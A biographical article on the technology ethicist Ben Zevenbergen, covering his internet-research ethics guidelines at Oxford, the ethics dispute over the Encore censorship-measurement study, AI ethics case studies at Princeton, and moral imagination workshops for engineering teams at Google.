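# The career and ideas of Ben Zevenbergen, technology ethicist

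## From technology law to research ethics at Oxford

Ben (Bendert) Zevenbergen is a technology ethicist who trained as a lawyer in the Netherlands. His work is about how engineers and computer scientists can take account of the people their projects affect while they can still change the design.

He practised law in Amsterdam and advised a member of the European Parliament before moving to the University of Oxford, where he was publishing by November 2013 and was a doctoral student by August 2014. At Oxford he ran a project on the ethics of internet research and released its guidelines in May 2016. The library record dates his doctoral thesis, *Internet users as vulnerable and at-risk human subjects*, to 2020. He also held a postdoctoral post at Princeton and then advised engineering teams at Google on ethics. Berkeley Lab's *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025), the notice for his September 30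 talk in California, describes Google as his most recent employer and says he was launching his own venture. In January 2026 he became one of the 13 fellows announced in Stanford's *Welcoming our 2026 Ethics and Technology Practitioner Fellows*. Stanford scheduled the non-residential fellowship to run until December.

### Law, Parliament and the six-year lag

In *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025), Zevenbergen says he played the drums, went to a conservatory and took a job at a record company. By his account, the company wanted to keep selling CDs and did not understand what the internet would do to its business, so he decided he would be more useful as a lawyer for the startups that understood. *Bendert Zevenbergen*, a profile from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, lists a master's in information law from the University of Amsterdam, followed by legal practice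 in that city in information technology and intellectual property.

The practice frustrated him. His clients were companies trying new things, but the statutes described older technology. The two sides would argue over whether a word in the law could be read to cover the new service, which he called "basically semantics", and the law seldom moved forward. He was talking about continental Europe, and acknowledged that common-law countries such as the United States might be different.

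According to his biographies on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Policy and Internet Blog*, Zevenbergen advised a Member of the European Parliament on the Digital Agenda, the European Union's programme for internet policy. The biographies don't name the member or give dates, but the one from August 2014 describes this as his latest job before Oxford.

There he ran into a different delay. Zevenbergen estimated that it takes about four years to enact a new law or improve an old one, and then perhaps two more before the law applies. Legislators who respond to a current problem therefore end up regulating it about six years later, when the technology has moved on. In *Ethical privacy guidelines for mobile connectivity measurements* (2013), an interview with the Oxford institute's blog, he pointed out, for example, that Europe still regulated personal data under a 1995 law and had postponed its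 revision to 2015.

This gap, which opens when technology changes faster than the law that governs it, is called the pacing problem. At Google, Zevenbergen used to draw it as a graph of complexity against time. The line for law starts above the line for technology, but technology climbs faster, and the two cross around the late 1990s or early 2000s. The graph isn't based on data, and he said he drew it partly to justify his own job. The six-year figure is likewise a practitioner's rule of thumb. He still saw value in legislation, because even a late law contains a lot of useful thought. In practice, though, engineers make the decisions during those six years.

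When he brought this problem to Oxford, people there told him that his questions were philosophical, which had not occurred to him. The philosopher James Moor had made a related argument about computer ethics in 1985. He argued that computers are so malleable that people keep finding uses for them that no policy covers, and he called the result a "policy vacuum". For Moor, the task of computer ethics was to find these vacuums, clear up the confused concepts around them and justify new policies. *Ethics in Networked Systems Research* (SMART 2015), a set of teaching slides from Zevenbergen's project, takes its account of the task from Moor.

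### When a measurement involves people

Zevenbergen applied the idea to network measurement, research that collects data on how the internet behaves, often through devices owned by people who do not know they are taking part. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a government blocks a news site. The natural test is to have computers inside the country request the site and record whether it loads. The researcher could ask volunteers to install an app that makes the requests, or hide an instruction in an ordinary web page so that every visitor's browser makes the request without the visitor noticing. Either way, the researcher is studying a filter in the network, but the request comes from a particular person's device, and anyone who keeps logs can see that person asking for a banned site.

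Universities have long had rules for human-subjects research, which collects data by interacting with living people or obtains identifiable private information about them. In the United States, a university committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews this research before it begins, and ethics boards do similar work elsewhere. A central requirement is informed consent, a person's agreement to take part after learning what the research involves and what its risks are. Volunteers who install the app can give informed consent, but visitors to the web page cannot.

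Many computer scientists thought that none of this concerned them, because they were studying machines. The arguments that Zevenbergen (2016) recorded from technologists in *Ethics in Networked Systems Research* include the claims that their work is "not 'human subject research'", that nobody had yet come to harm, and that asking for consent would severely limit the data. According to the SMART 2015 slides, however, measuring data flows often means measuring behaviour. The slides also note that medicine and psychology have strict and widely understood rules, while in internet engineering these questions were fairly new and it was not obvious that another field's practices would fit.

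Ethics boards were not well placed to correct the mistake. In the 2013 interview, Zevenbergen imagined a board reading that a system will "monitor routing dynamics, by analysing packet traces collected from cell towers". Few people would notice a privacy concern in that sentence, although the traces may show where somebody has been and whom they called.

In *Internet Engineering meets Philosophy*, his slides for a 2015 meeting of network operators, Zevenbergen called consent meaningless if users do not understand how their devices work or where their data goes. It is also meaningless if the engineers do not know what they are asking people to risk. Some websites are far more sensitive in one country than in another, some countries may lack the rule of law, and a government might treat a paid volunteer as a spy. He advised talking to local lawyers or fellow engineers before starting.

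### The Oxford project

Zevenbergen's first attempt at rules was a narrower set of privacy guidelines for research that uses mobile phone data, which he published in 2013 with three colleagues, Ian Brown, Joss Wright and David Erdos. The detail that makes such a dataset useful also makes the people in it identifiable. The four deliberately avoided the word "anonymisation" because others can often re-identify people by linking one dataset to another. They asked researchers to consider this risk at every stage of the design, and sometimes to give other scientists controlled access instead of releasing the data openly. They did not require zero risk, because that would have left only useless data to publish.

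At the Oxford Internet Institute, Zevenbergen led "Ethics in Networked Systems Research", a project that widened the subject from privacy to ethics in general. On March 13, 2015, about 25 philosophers, ethicists and internet engineers met for the project at Green Templeton College to discuss hypothetical cases and improve a draft of new guidelines. The participant list in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Philosophy meets Internet Engineering* (2015) includes the philosophers Luciano Floridi, Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg, and on the technical side Jon Crowcroft of Cambridge, Arturo Filastò of the Tor Project (which makes software for anonymous browsing) and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google Research. Brown and Wright also took part.

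A larger meeting followed on August 21 in London, at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. Its organisers kept receiving papers that looked ethically doubtful, among them the Encore study of web censorship, and had no procedure for judging them. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2015), 55 people from computer science, philosophy, law and the social sciences split into small mixed groups and debated the papers that participants had submitted. Their main recommendation was to replace the one-time verdict of an ethics board or programme committee with a dialogue, in which reviewers and researchers work on the design together. They had practical suggestions too:

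- Researchers who cannot get informed consent should put their effort into reducing the risk to users.
- Before a study abroad, a team should run only a few test probes, and then discuss the likely social effects with people who know the country.
- Conferences should turn rejected papers into fictional cases, so that others can learn from them without a "hall of shame".

The project also taught its approach to students. In an exercise from the SMART 2015 slides, groups of four design a measurement study with no ethical limits. Two members then act as the ethics board and question the design, and the other two answer them.

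The Open Technology Fund, an American funder of internet-freedom projects, funded Zevenbergen as a Senior Information Controls Fellow, hosted by the Oxford institute. Information controls are the ways governments and companies block, slow or monitor what people read and send. During the doctorate he was also a visiting researcher in the internet policy and governance group at HIIG in Berlin.

### How engineers and ethicists argued

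The project's best-known claim is that engineers tend to be consequentialists, while ethics boards, policy makers and affected communities lean towards deontology. Zevenbergen (2015) wrote in *GTC Ethics in Internet Engineering* that engineers judge an act by its results, so they fix a research goal and look for the most efficient way to reach it. The other groups judge an act by whether it respects certain duties or rules, whatever it achieves. He argued that because most people cannot easily check what is inside the hardware and software an engineer has built, they care more about how the engineer behaves than about the promised benefit.

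He published this four days before the March workshop, so it was a premise he brought to the discussions rather than a conclusion from them. The cases in his slides only partly fit it.

In one case, someone had mapped the internet by illegally using half a million devices. The defence was that this produced the best dataset of its kind, that the project had followed the design rule "be nice and don't break things", and that everyone could now use the data. The ethicists' side asked who owned the devices and whether this set an acceptable precedent. Those questions fit the contrast, but the same side also asked about consequences, namely what ethical harm would come from *not* having the information.

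Another case concerned Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and writers. Hackers had copied the whole site and released the data. A researcher who had wanted to study Patreon called this a gift and argued that nobody could expect privacy in material that was already out, saying "it was private until it wasn't". This argument was about what people are entitled to, not about the effects of using the data. In his 2016 slides, Zevenbergen replied that the users did expect privacy when they wrote. He also addressed effects, arguing that using the data might condone the theft and encourage more hacking "for science". He then asked what one would say if the data came from a petition site campaigning against the death penalty for homosexuality in Uganda.

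Both sides used both kinds of argument. A more reliable difference between them was whose interests they counted. The technologists weighed the gain in knowledge against harm they could already see. The ethicists started from the owners of the devices and accounts, and wanted the researcher to show that these people would be safe.

### The guidelines

Zevenbergen released the finished guidelines on May 3, 2016. His announcement, *Launching Ethics Guidelines* (2016), addresses them to technical researchers and the "gatekeepers" of ethics standards at universities, journals, conferences and funders. He called the method "iterative reflexivity". Before anyone collects data, the team and its reviewers work through a series of questions, change the design to reduce the risks they find, and go through the questions again. The 2016 slides set out four steps, and the app that tests for a blocked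 news site can illustrate them.

1. **Put the project in context.** The team writes down its aim, everyone the project touches and every new flow of information it creates. It then asks who gains or loses power, whether the results are politically sensitive, which laws apply, and which values are at stake, such as privacy, trust and autonomy. With the app, the new flow is a record that a volunteer's phone asked for a banned site. A defence that works in the researcher's country ("the app did it, not me") may be worthless in the volunteer's.
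2. **Assess the moral dilemmas.** Here the dilemma is public knowledge of censorship against danger to the volunteer. The researcher first answers by intuition, then asks what consequentialism and deontology would each recommend, and whether any other theory helps.
3. **Evaluate alternatives.** The team considers a narrower research question, a different technology or another method. It might drop the most dangerous sites from the list, or rent a server in the country and use no volunteers at all.
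4. **Justify the result.** The team states the dilemmas that remain, defends its choices and drafts a consent sheet. The guidelines also cover cases in which consent is not feasible.

Two careful teams could follow these steps, answer every question and still disagree about whether to run the app. Zevenbergen told the network operators in 2015 that the aim was to give engineers, ethics boards, lawyers and affected communities a starting point for discussion, not to prescribe designs. But the procedure does require a team to consider the volunteer before data collection starts and to write down why the risk is acceptable.

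Working through the guidelines also takes time. The person who forwarded Zevenbergen's announcement to a Tor Project mailing list admitted to being intimidated by their length, and liked the page of summary questions best. Charles Ess, a media scholar at the University of Oslo, recommended the guidelines to fellow internet researchers as "a fine primer" in *new resource in internet research ethics*.

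Later evidence suggests that this second reaction is common. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) studied 16 researchers in one European measurement group. They still struggled with consent, unintended harm and the review process. For practical help, they relied more on mentors, supervisors and the ethics sections of leading conference papers than on formal guidelines such as the Menlo Report, which extended biomedical research ethics to computing. Some said those ethics sections were often inconsistent or included for show.

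## The Encore dispute and the doctoral thesis

The web page that makes its visitors request banned sites was a real project called Encore. Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, computer scientists then at Georgia Tech, built it. Zevenbergen raised doubts about it as a student and later co-wrote an analysis of its ethics.

### How Encore worked

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) describes a way to measure censorship from inside a country using ordinary browsers, with only a few website owners as volunteers.

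The method depends on how web pages borrow material from one another. A page can display an image stored on a different site. For security, the browser won't let the page read most of what that other site sends, but it does tell the page whether the image loaded. Encore uses that one piece of information:

1. A website owner adds a line of code to a page.
2. When somebody opens the page, the browser fetches a small task from Encore's server.
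3. The task makes the browser request something from the site under test, for example its icon, without displaying it.
4. The browser registers whether the icon loaded. If a censor blocks the site, it won't.
5. The browser sends the result to the researchers, who infer the visitor's country from the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

Icons also fail to load when the wifi drops, so one failure is weak evidence of censorship. Burnett and Feamster assumed that without censorship at least 70% of attempts would succeed. They counted a site as blocked in a country if a 70% success rate would produce so few successes at most 5% of the time, and if the site passed the same test elsewhere. With 20 attempts from one country, 10 or fewer successes would meet the first condition.

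They collected seven months of measurements between May 2014 and January 2015. At least 17 volunteers ran the code on their sites, and 141,626 results came from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries. China, India, the United Kingdom and Brazil each supplied at least 1,000 results, and Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia more than 100 each. The results confirmed that Pakistan, Iran and China blocked YouTube, and that China and Iran blocked Twitter and Facebook. Encore could detect that a site was unreachable, but not how the censor had blocked it.

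### Zevenbergen's questions

When Encore went live in March 2014, it tested a much longer list of over 300 web addresses. They came from Herdict, a Harvard project that collects users' reports of blocked sites, and Herdict's list included the sites of human rights and press freedom organisations.

According to Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, Zevenbergen contacted the team soon after the launch, worried that people in some countries could get into trouble over requests they had never agreed to make. After talking with him, the researchers limited the tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Browsers contact these sites all the time while loading ordinary pages, for instance to show a Facebook Like button, so one more request would hardly stand out.

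Burnett and Feamster's published timeline fits this account, though it doesn't name Zevenbergen. They began discussing the ethics with "a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute" on March 18, 2014, and cut the list to a few sites on May 5 "out of ethical concern". They also consulted ethics experts at Harvard's Berkman Center and at Citizen Lab, so Zevenbergen may not have been the only influence. By May 5, visitors' browsers had been requesting sites from the longer lists for at least six weeks. The team used results from those lists in papers it submitted to two other conferences that year. Only the SIGCOMM submission of January 2015 relied on the short list.

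The change made the study safer but less informative. Researchers already knew that China blocked Facebook, but they know much less about small, obscure sites. Burnett and Feamster acknowledged that the most interesting addresses to test may also be the most likely to get a visitor into trouble.

### Two ethics boards and a conference committee

The IRBs at Georgia Tech and Princeton both declined to review Encore because it did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information and so was not human-subjects research. Georgia Tech's board declined informally before the launch and officially in September 2014, when the researchers asked again because reviewers at another conference had been sceptical. Princeton's board reached the same decision in February 2015, after Feamster had moved there.

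This settled only whether the boards had to review the project, not whether it was ethical. The SIGCOMM 2015 committee still gave the boards' answer a lot of weight. In a statement printed above the paper's abstract, the committee said it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not gone to their IRBs, or if the IRBs had found the research unethical. The authors had gone, and the boards "did not flag the research as unethical", though the same is true of any project a board declines to examine.

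The committee members had objections of their own, which they set out in a public review of the paper:

- When an advertising tracker makes a browser contact another site, the request at least notionally reflects what the user wanted. Encore's requests don't.
- Users could face punishment in countries without due process.
- Most people who live with censorship would probably refuse to take part.

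After a heated debate, the committee accepted the paper for its technical contribution but did not endorse the technique or the experiments. It also proposed that future guidelines say researchers should not expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without informed consent. According to Salganik, SIGCOMM had never attached such a statement to a paper before.

A conference committee is an odd body to make this decision. The main argument for using one is that its members understand the technology, which many IRBs do not. But they see a paper only after the experiment is over, so rejecting Encore in 2015 could not have undone the requests it had already sent from visitors' browsers. Committees also seldom include an ethicist, and they disband after each conference, so the next one starts without any record of how the last one reasoned.

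### The analysis under the Menlo Report

These criticisms of committees come from *No Encore for Encore?*, which Zevenbergen published in December 2015 with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Zevenbergen worked on it as part of his Open Technology Fund fellowship. Both authors were close to the subject. Feamster was also at Princeton by then, and in an earlier version, *Ethical Considerations for Web based Censorship Measurement* (2015), Narayanan disclosed that he had advised a master's thesis that used a similar method. The student had bought cheap online advertisements and put the measurement code inside them, which lets researchers choose a country and doesn't require a website owner's help.

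The two authors roughly followed the structure of *The Menlo Report* by Dittrich and Kenneally (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security published as guidance for computing research, without legal force. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research: respect for persons, which leads to informed consent; beneficence, which means weighing harms against benefits; and justice, which means sharing burdens and benefits fairly. Dittrich and Kenneally added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which includes transparency and accountability.

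The Menlo approach begins with a complete list of the people a project could affect. Encore could affect anyone in the world who opens a participating page. The tested site, the censor and the networks between the visitor and the site may all record the visitor's IP address. Narayanan and Zevenbergen concluded that nobody could analyse all these people's situations individually.

They also asked whether the visitors were human subjects. An IP address might count as identifiable private information. European data rules and American medical privacy rules treated it as identifying, but the US office for research ethics had issued no formal position. The US definition also covers people whose data a researcher obtains through an intervention. Encore arguably was an intervention, because Dittrich and Kenneally hold that the term can include manipulating someone's computing device. But the data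 was about the censor, not the visitor, and Encore would have worked at least as well if robots could have done the browsing.

Narayanan and Zevenbergen found that Encore did not yet meet the standard definition of human-subjects research, but that definition may be the wrong test. In *The Menlo Report*, Dittrich and Kenneally propose asking whether research could harm people, even those who are not its subjects. By that standard, researchers would have to consider possible harm to a website visitor in Tehran even if they were studying only Iran's internet filter.

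Censors tend to work in secret, but measurement can reveal what they block and help engineers build tools to get around it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen considered these benefits significant, with some reservations. Some kinds of censorship are easier to detect than others, which can distort the overall picture. Scholars also disagree about whether censorship is always bad. Narayanan and Zevenbergen cite one who judges it by how openly and accountably a government decides what to block.

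Burnett and Feamster defended Encore against the charge of harm by pointing out that ordinary web pages already constantly send browsers to places their users have never heard of. One count found that the 50 most popular sites had an average of 64 tracking mechanisms each. US research rules similarly define "minimal risk" as risk no greater than people meet in daily life.

Narayanan and Zevenbergen accepted the description of the web but not all the conclusions drawn from it. They argued that trackers violate users' expectations too, and that if academics justify themselves by what advertisers do, the result could be an "ethical race to the bottom". The comparison also depends on the site, since a request to Facebook looks like normal traffic but repeated requests to a banned religious site do not.

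It is hard to establish how often governments punish people just for requesting a page. Roger Dingledine, the leader of the Tor Project, saw "little reprisal against passive consumers of information". Narayanan and Zevenbergen countered with the example of the US National Security Agency's monitoring of visits to pornography sites, which it planned to use to discredit people it considered radicalisers. Neither point shows how likely a visitor in a particular country is to face reprisal. That uncertainty is a good reason for the short list, which works even if reprisals are common.

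Encore's own website showed, at the bottom of the page, how many measurements its visitors had made and a link to opt out of future ones. Visitors could therefore have taken part before they found the link. Burnett and Feamster told other website owners that they believed there was no requirement to inform visitors, but explained how to do it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen thought this put legal compliance ahead of ethical obligation. They suggested a more prominent notice, like the cookie banners on European sites, and a rule that every participating website must show one.

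Encore appeared to be legal in the United States. The legal scholar Jonathan Mayer argued that it bypassed no security protection and stopped when a user opted out, the two things American courts looked for. Its legality elsewhere was uncertain. A Chinese official might interpret a request for a Falun Gong site as support for the banned movement, or treat the measurement as espionage. Narayanan and Zevenbergen allowed that researchers may sometimes be justified in breaking a law that is against the public interest if they accept responsibility for the consequences, but with Encore the visitor would appear to be the one breaking the law.

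The analysis reaches no verdict on whether Burnett and Feamster should have run the study. Its authors found "no easy answers", but thought the team could mitigate the potential harms and should have been more open.

### Should the researchers have asked?

The SIGCOMM committee thought informed consent would deal with its main concern. Burnett and Feamster gave three reasons for not seeking it.

The Encore researchers gave practicality as one reason for not seeking informed consent. They argued that they would have had to explain web trackers and requests between sites to people who speak many languages, which would have drastically reduced the number of measurements. Narayanan and Zevenbergen replied that this merely restates the conflict between large-scale research and established ethics, and that it doesn't excuse the lack of a clear notice, which is much easier to provide than full consent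 is to obtain.

Burnett and Feamster also argued that requiring consent would make Encore little different from the tools that already existed, which depended on activists and researchers who knowingly put themselves in danger. Narayanan and Zevenbergen did not answer this separately, but the committee suspected that most people under censorship would refuse consent. If that is correct, much of the data Encore adds to what the older tools collect comes from people who would have refused.

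Their best argument was that asking users for consent could put them at greater risk. People who know nothing about the test can honestly deny having tried to open a banned site, but they lose that defense if they click "I agree". The reply was that plausible deniability may not protect anyone in a country without independent courts or fair trials. That is fair about the worst regimes, but it doesn't show that consent would make people there safer.

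Burnett and Feamster went further and wrote that consent never decreases the risk to users. This is right for one person who agrees to take part, but consent can reduce the risk across a whole population because people who know they are in danger can stay out.

In a public opinion survey by a researcher named Schechter, most respondents judged unconstrained use of Encore highly unethical. Burnett and Feamster, who cite the survey, objected that respondents had not been told about the risks of ordinary browsing, the benefits of the research or safer ways of running it.

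### Scale against caution

Several of these disputes stem from a disagreement about whether more participants are a good thing. Computer scientists admire systems that scale, meaning that they can grow by adding machines with little extra human work. Narayanan and Zevenbergen note that web companies boast of having more than a million users per engineer. But researchers in fields that experiment on people try to use the fewest subjects that will give a statistically sound answer.

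Encore's own statistics show how much these aims can differ. If a country blocks a site completely, three failures in three attempts would already pass Burnett and Feamster's test, because at a 70% success rate the chance of that is 0.3³, or 2.7%. They had at least 1,000 measurements from China. A careful team would want more than three, since internet providers in one country may block different sites and censors change what they block, which Encore was meant to track over time. But unlike a study that aims for few subjects, a system for continuous worldwide measurement has no point at which it can stop.

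Scale also makes it harder to do the ethics properly. A small team can learn the law and politics of three countries, but not of 170. Encore's server chose the task for each visitor, so the researchers could in principle have tested sensitive sites only in countries they had studied, but they would have given up the global coverage that made the system attractive.

Getting consent has remained a problem since Encore. One researcher interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* had scanned the entire internet, and estimated that getting consent would have meant writing to the administrators of 60,000 networks and waiting a few years for replies. Another relied on "implied consent" because there were too many people to ask.

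### The thesis

Zevenbergen's doctorate began as a study of privacy rather than research ethics. According to HIIG, it aimed to strengthen the theory of information privacy so that organisations could better assess how a new technology affects privacy. In September 2015, the ethics guidelines were still a "side project", according to the biography under his report on the SIGCOMM workshop.

The thesis took up the same subject as the side project. *Internet users as vulnerable and at-risk human subjects* (2020) is, according to its subtitle, a review of research ethics law for technical internet research. In the abstract, Zevenbergen says that computer science goes through ethics reviews similar to those in other disciplines, even though its research is vastly different, especially on the internet, where many of the data points are devices that people own and operate. The library catalogue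 lists V. Nash under "Other Authors" but does not identify Nash as the supervisor.

The title calls internet users human subjects, a position the two IRBs had rejected in Encore's case. It also calls them vulnerable, a term that in research ethics covers people who get special protection because they cannot decide for themselves, such as young children. Most of Encore's visitors were presumably capable adults, but they could not decide whether to allow a request they didn't know their browser was making.

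### What conferences require now

The field's main conferences now state their expectations in more detail. The ACM Internet Measurement Conference (IMC) *Submission Instructions* for 2025 require every paper to include an appendix headed "Ethics" and list the evaluation of censorship among the sensitive topics that authors should discuss there. Work involving human subjects needs either an IRB's approval or an exemption, which the IRB or the authors may determine, and the authors must submit a copy of the form behind that decision. IMC also has its own Ethics Committee for cases of concern, because one institution's approval "may not align with community norms". IMC kept these rules for 2026.

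SIGCOMM requires the ethics statement to be in the main body of the paper, as its *Submission Instructions* for 2025 already did. For 2026, it asks for voluntary and informed consent if a study involves human subjects "or other people are placed at risk". That would cover Encore's visitors even if an IRB decided they were not human subjects. The committee also judges the ethics of each paper for itself, even when an IRB has approved the research. The organisers point authors to the Menlo Report, the ethics policy of the Association for Computing Machinery and a 2007 paper on data sharing for further guidance, but don't mention Zevenbergen's guidelines.

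Authors can still meet the ethics requirements with very little reflection. Both conferences accept the single sentence "This work does not raise any ethical issues" where it is appropriate, and *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* notes that many papers offer little more than that. The timing problem also remains. IMC requires advance approval only for human-subjects research, so if an IRB decides that a project like Encore is outside its jurisdiction, the researchers could again finish collecting data before a conference committee reviews the ethics.

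## Princeton, Google and the moral imagination workshops

Zevenbergen took a post at Princeton before finishing his Oxford thesis. His later biographies call it a postdoc, but his title at the time varied. An undated talk notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) lists him as a "visiting professional specialist". Princeton Engineering's *Princeton collaboration brings new insights to the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) lists him as a visiting research fellow, but a month later the podcast DataTalk (2019) still used "visiting professional specialist". The University Center for Human Values, Princeton's forum for research on ethics, supported the position.

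Zevenbergen was a visiting scholar at Princeton University for three years, according to *Moral Imagination in Technology Development* (2023), the university's notice for a seminar he gave there in April 2023. The record of dates is incomplete, but he was organising events at Princeton by spring 2017 and was still there in early 2019, so the three years must fall somewhere between 2016 and 2020.

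### Two workshops in 2017

In spring 2017, Zevenbergen and Kate Sim held a workshop at Princeton on technology for people affected by gender-based violence. Advocates who worked on partner violence and sex work met engineers, designers and academics.

In *Design Ethics for Gender-Based Violence and Safety Technologies*, Sim and Zevenbergen show how one feature can protect some people and endanger others. Survivors can use a phone's location finder to let friends know where they are, but abusers can also use it to stalk them. Default settings matter because few people change them. If a phone displays incoming texts in full by default, an abusive partner can read them without unlocking it. Many survivors, including sex workers, avoid the police and won't press an alarm button that calls them. Sim and Zevenbergen think a button that directs a particular group to local help could include more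 of the people who need it, even though it has fewer potential users. They advise developers to design such tools with the people concerned, and to ask first whether there should be an app at all.

The other workshop, in Toronto, was organised by Zevenbergen, Corinne Cath and Christiaan van Veen, who brought together technologists, lawyers, officials and campaigners to discuss human rights in internet technology. Human rights law is mainly about states, but private companies build most of the technology. Cath and colleagues recommended treating human rights as a legal minimum and looking beyond privacy and free expression to rights such as equality and work. They also warned that rights can conflict, as free speech does with protection from abuse, and acknowledged that developers had few methods for dealing with these issues. Zevenbergen later spent much of his time at Google on a method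 for ethical questions more generally.

### Philosophy for engineers

Zevenbergen's task at Princeton was to explore how to get philosophy into engineering education. He told an audience at Berkeley Lab that the heads of engineering and philosophy had decided to take the problem seriously, and that he "happened to be walking around at the time". Steven Kelts now leads the work. His "Agile Ethics" programme teaches computer science and engineering undergraduates to consider ethical issues within their professional workflows, according to Tech Policy Press.

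Zevenbergen also helped produce a set of teaching cases on AI. According to Princeton CITP's *Princeton Dialogues of AI and Ethics*, philosophers, political theorists and machine learning experts met in October 2017 and March 2018 to discuss real situations, and Princeton released the first four cases that spring. Princeton Engineering credits Zevenbergen and the political theorist Chloé Bakalar with key roles in coordinating and writing them.

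The collection grew to six case studies. *Case Study PDFs*, from the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, covers a healthcare app, sound identification, schools, law enforcement chatbots, automated hiring and public sector data. The writers fictionalized each real situation, much as the SIGCOMM workshop had suggested doing with rejected papers. The hiring case deals with fairness and irreconcilable conceptions of it. Melissa Lane, who directed the University Center for Human Values, said philosophers had always known there were different views of fairness, but hadn't always had to work out what follows from choosing one and building it into an algorithm.

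Zevenbergen was also first author of *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2018), written with Finlayson and colleagues. The paper brought together researchers from computing, law and neuroscience to consider whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, a status that companies already have for some purposes.

### A job without a description

Zevenbergen seems to have joined Google in 2019 or 2020. No public biography gives the year, but in September 2025 he said he had worked mostly on technology and consumer products for the previous five or six years. By April 2023 his title was Responsible Innovation Ethics & Policy Advisor.

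Zevenbergen recalled at Berkeley Lab that, on his first day at Google, the head of machine learning told him she knew the company needed ethicists but didn't really know what they did. She gave him six to twelve months to try as many projects as he could. They would then write his job description based on what had worked.

Zevenbergen found that talking at engineers "with philosophical words" helped nobody, so he drew diagrams and asked them to draw their own. One diagram he always used starts with a world that contains problem A. The problem persists if nobody intervenes, but engineers who intervene may solve A and create problems B and C. He told teams that he was there to examine this new world, not their technology, and that they should decide which world they wanted and work backwards to what they ought to do today.

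He supported this with an argument from the philosophy of technology. Its premises are that humans and their tools have always shaped each other, that people build their intentions and values into what they make, and that individuals can hardly stop the joint evolution of humans and technology. He concluded that engineers' decisions are ethical and political, and that engineers are to an important extent responsible for where this evolution leads. The last premise is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because we don't usually hold people responsible for what they cannot stop. The argument works better for groups, which can do more than individuals, and Zevenbergen's method at Google was designed for whole teams.

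### Why a review board comes too late

Google already had boards that checked projects against its AI principles and its privacy and security standards. Zevenbergen thought these reviews worked "to some extent" but were unpopular. A team might work on a project for two years and then have ethicists reject it just before launch. The engineers would feel they had wasted that part of their careers, which was a poor basis for working with ethicists in future.

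Zevenbergen and a colleague, Amanda McCroskery, created a programme that begins much earlier than most ethics reviews. They and six co-authors explain it in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from the pacing problem, which leaves companies to make ethical decisions that the law does not settle. At a company like Google, fairly independent teams make many of these decisions before they take a proposal to senior managers. A vague idea can become a concrete plan within weeks, and most reviews happen after the team has already chosen among the possible designs.

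Ethics training can come earlier, but it usually teaches people one at a time. An engineer who returns from a course with doubts about a product still has to persuade the team. Colleagues may not share the vocabulary, or may fear that the discussion will never end. Several may have the same doubts but keep quiet because each thinks the others disagree, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

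The drawback of starting early is that nobody knows yet what the technology will do. Zevenbergen cited David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that people cannot foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the need is apparent, change is expensive and slow. Zevenbergen added that companies can now change software on their own servers more easily. He still wanted to join a project as early as possible, and accepted that his team's predictions would never be quite right. Lange and colleagues therefore present the workshops as a supplement to review boards.

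### Inside a workshop

The programme takes the term "moral imagination" from the business ethicist Patricia Werhane. Moral imagination is the ability to see that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that reveal new options or considerations. Zevenbergen said that even a team with members from India, Japan, America and the Netherlands would have a narrow view, because its members had all learned similar ways of identifying and solving problems.

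Lange and colleagues want to strengthen three capabilities. Ethical awareness is noticing the values, risks and rights involved in a decision. Ethical deliberation is reasoning about them when they conflict, and ethical commitment is turning the result into concrete plans. If this succeeds, engineers stop seeing ethics as outside their job.

A typical workshop lasted a week, with eight to twelve hours of sessions, and had four steps: reflection, expansion, evaluation and action. By October 2023, Google had held more than 40 or more than 50 of them (the paper gives both figures).

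Reflection brings out what the team already believes. Facilitators ask people why they chose this team over another, such as YouTube's, and take detailed notes. Then they explain what ethical values are, show the engineers their own words and ask them to label the values they find. Zevenbergen said teams typically found 40 to 60 and spent up to an hour negotiating which four or five should guide the work.

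People who choose the same value may mean different things by it. For privacy, the facilitators drew a graph on which participants could point to their own position. One axis ran from "individual right" to "social good", and the other from a right to be left alone to a right to control information.

Teams also compared their product with older ones. Zevenbergen gave the example of glasses with built-in cameras. Teslas had cameras on all sides first, but people can wear glasses into a shared restroom, so a policy that is right for the car may be wrong for the glasses.

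### Intentional Rain

In the expansion step, the team tests its values against other people's interests. The main exercise is role-play based on a technomoral scenario, a short story about a future technology. Science fiction writers employed by Google helped write a new story for each team, set five or ten years ahead and based on a product like the team's own.

*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete example about a fictional technology. Using a fictional technology gives developers some distance from their own work, which helps them see it afresh.

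The story is set in 2034. Intentional Rain, a research company in Dublin, has worked with the United Nations on machines that change air pressure to steer rain clouds. A huge machine learning model decides where to use them. The company sends rain to a region where years of drought and wildfire have ruined farming, and the people of a country called Dryland celebrate.

Six weeks later the press reports that heavy rain has washed away topsoil in Dryland and reduced its harvests. Rainfall has dropped steeply just southeast of the target region. In neighbouring Beeland, honeybees are disappearing and crops are doing badly. The company can't explain why, because it has to investigate both the global weather and its own model. Beeland's president says the country does not consent, while a prominent scientist argues that the climate crisis makes such risks necessary.

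A facilitator reads the story aloud without judging anyone in it. Participants then take one of five roles, alone or in groups:

- Beeland's farmers describe their losses and press politicians for a remedy.
- Environmental activists speak about climate change and biodiversity.
- Journalists ask whom the company consulted and why it rejected the alternatives.
- Intentional Rain's engineers defend their trade-offs and propose repairs.
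- A UN spokesperson reconsiders the decision to back the project.

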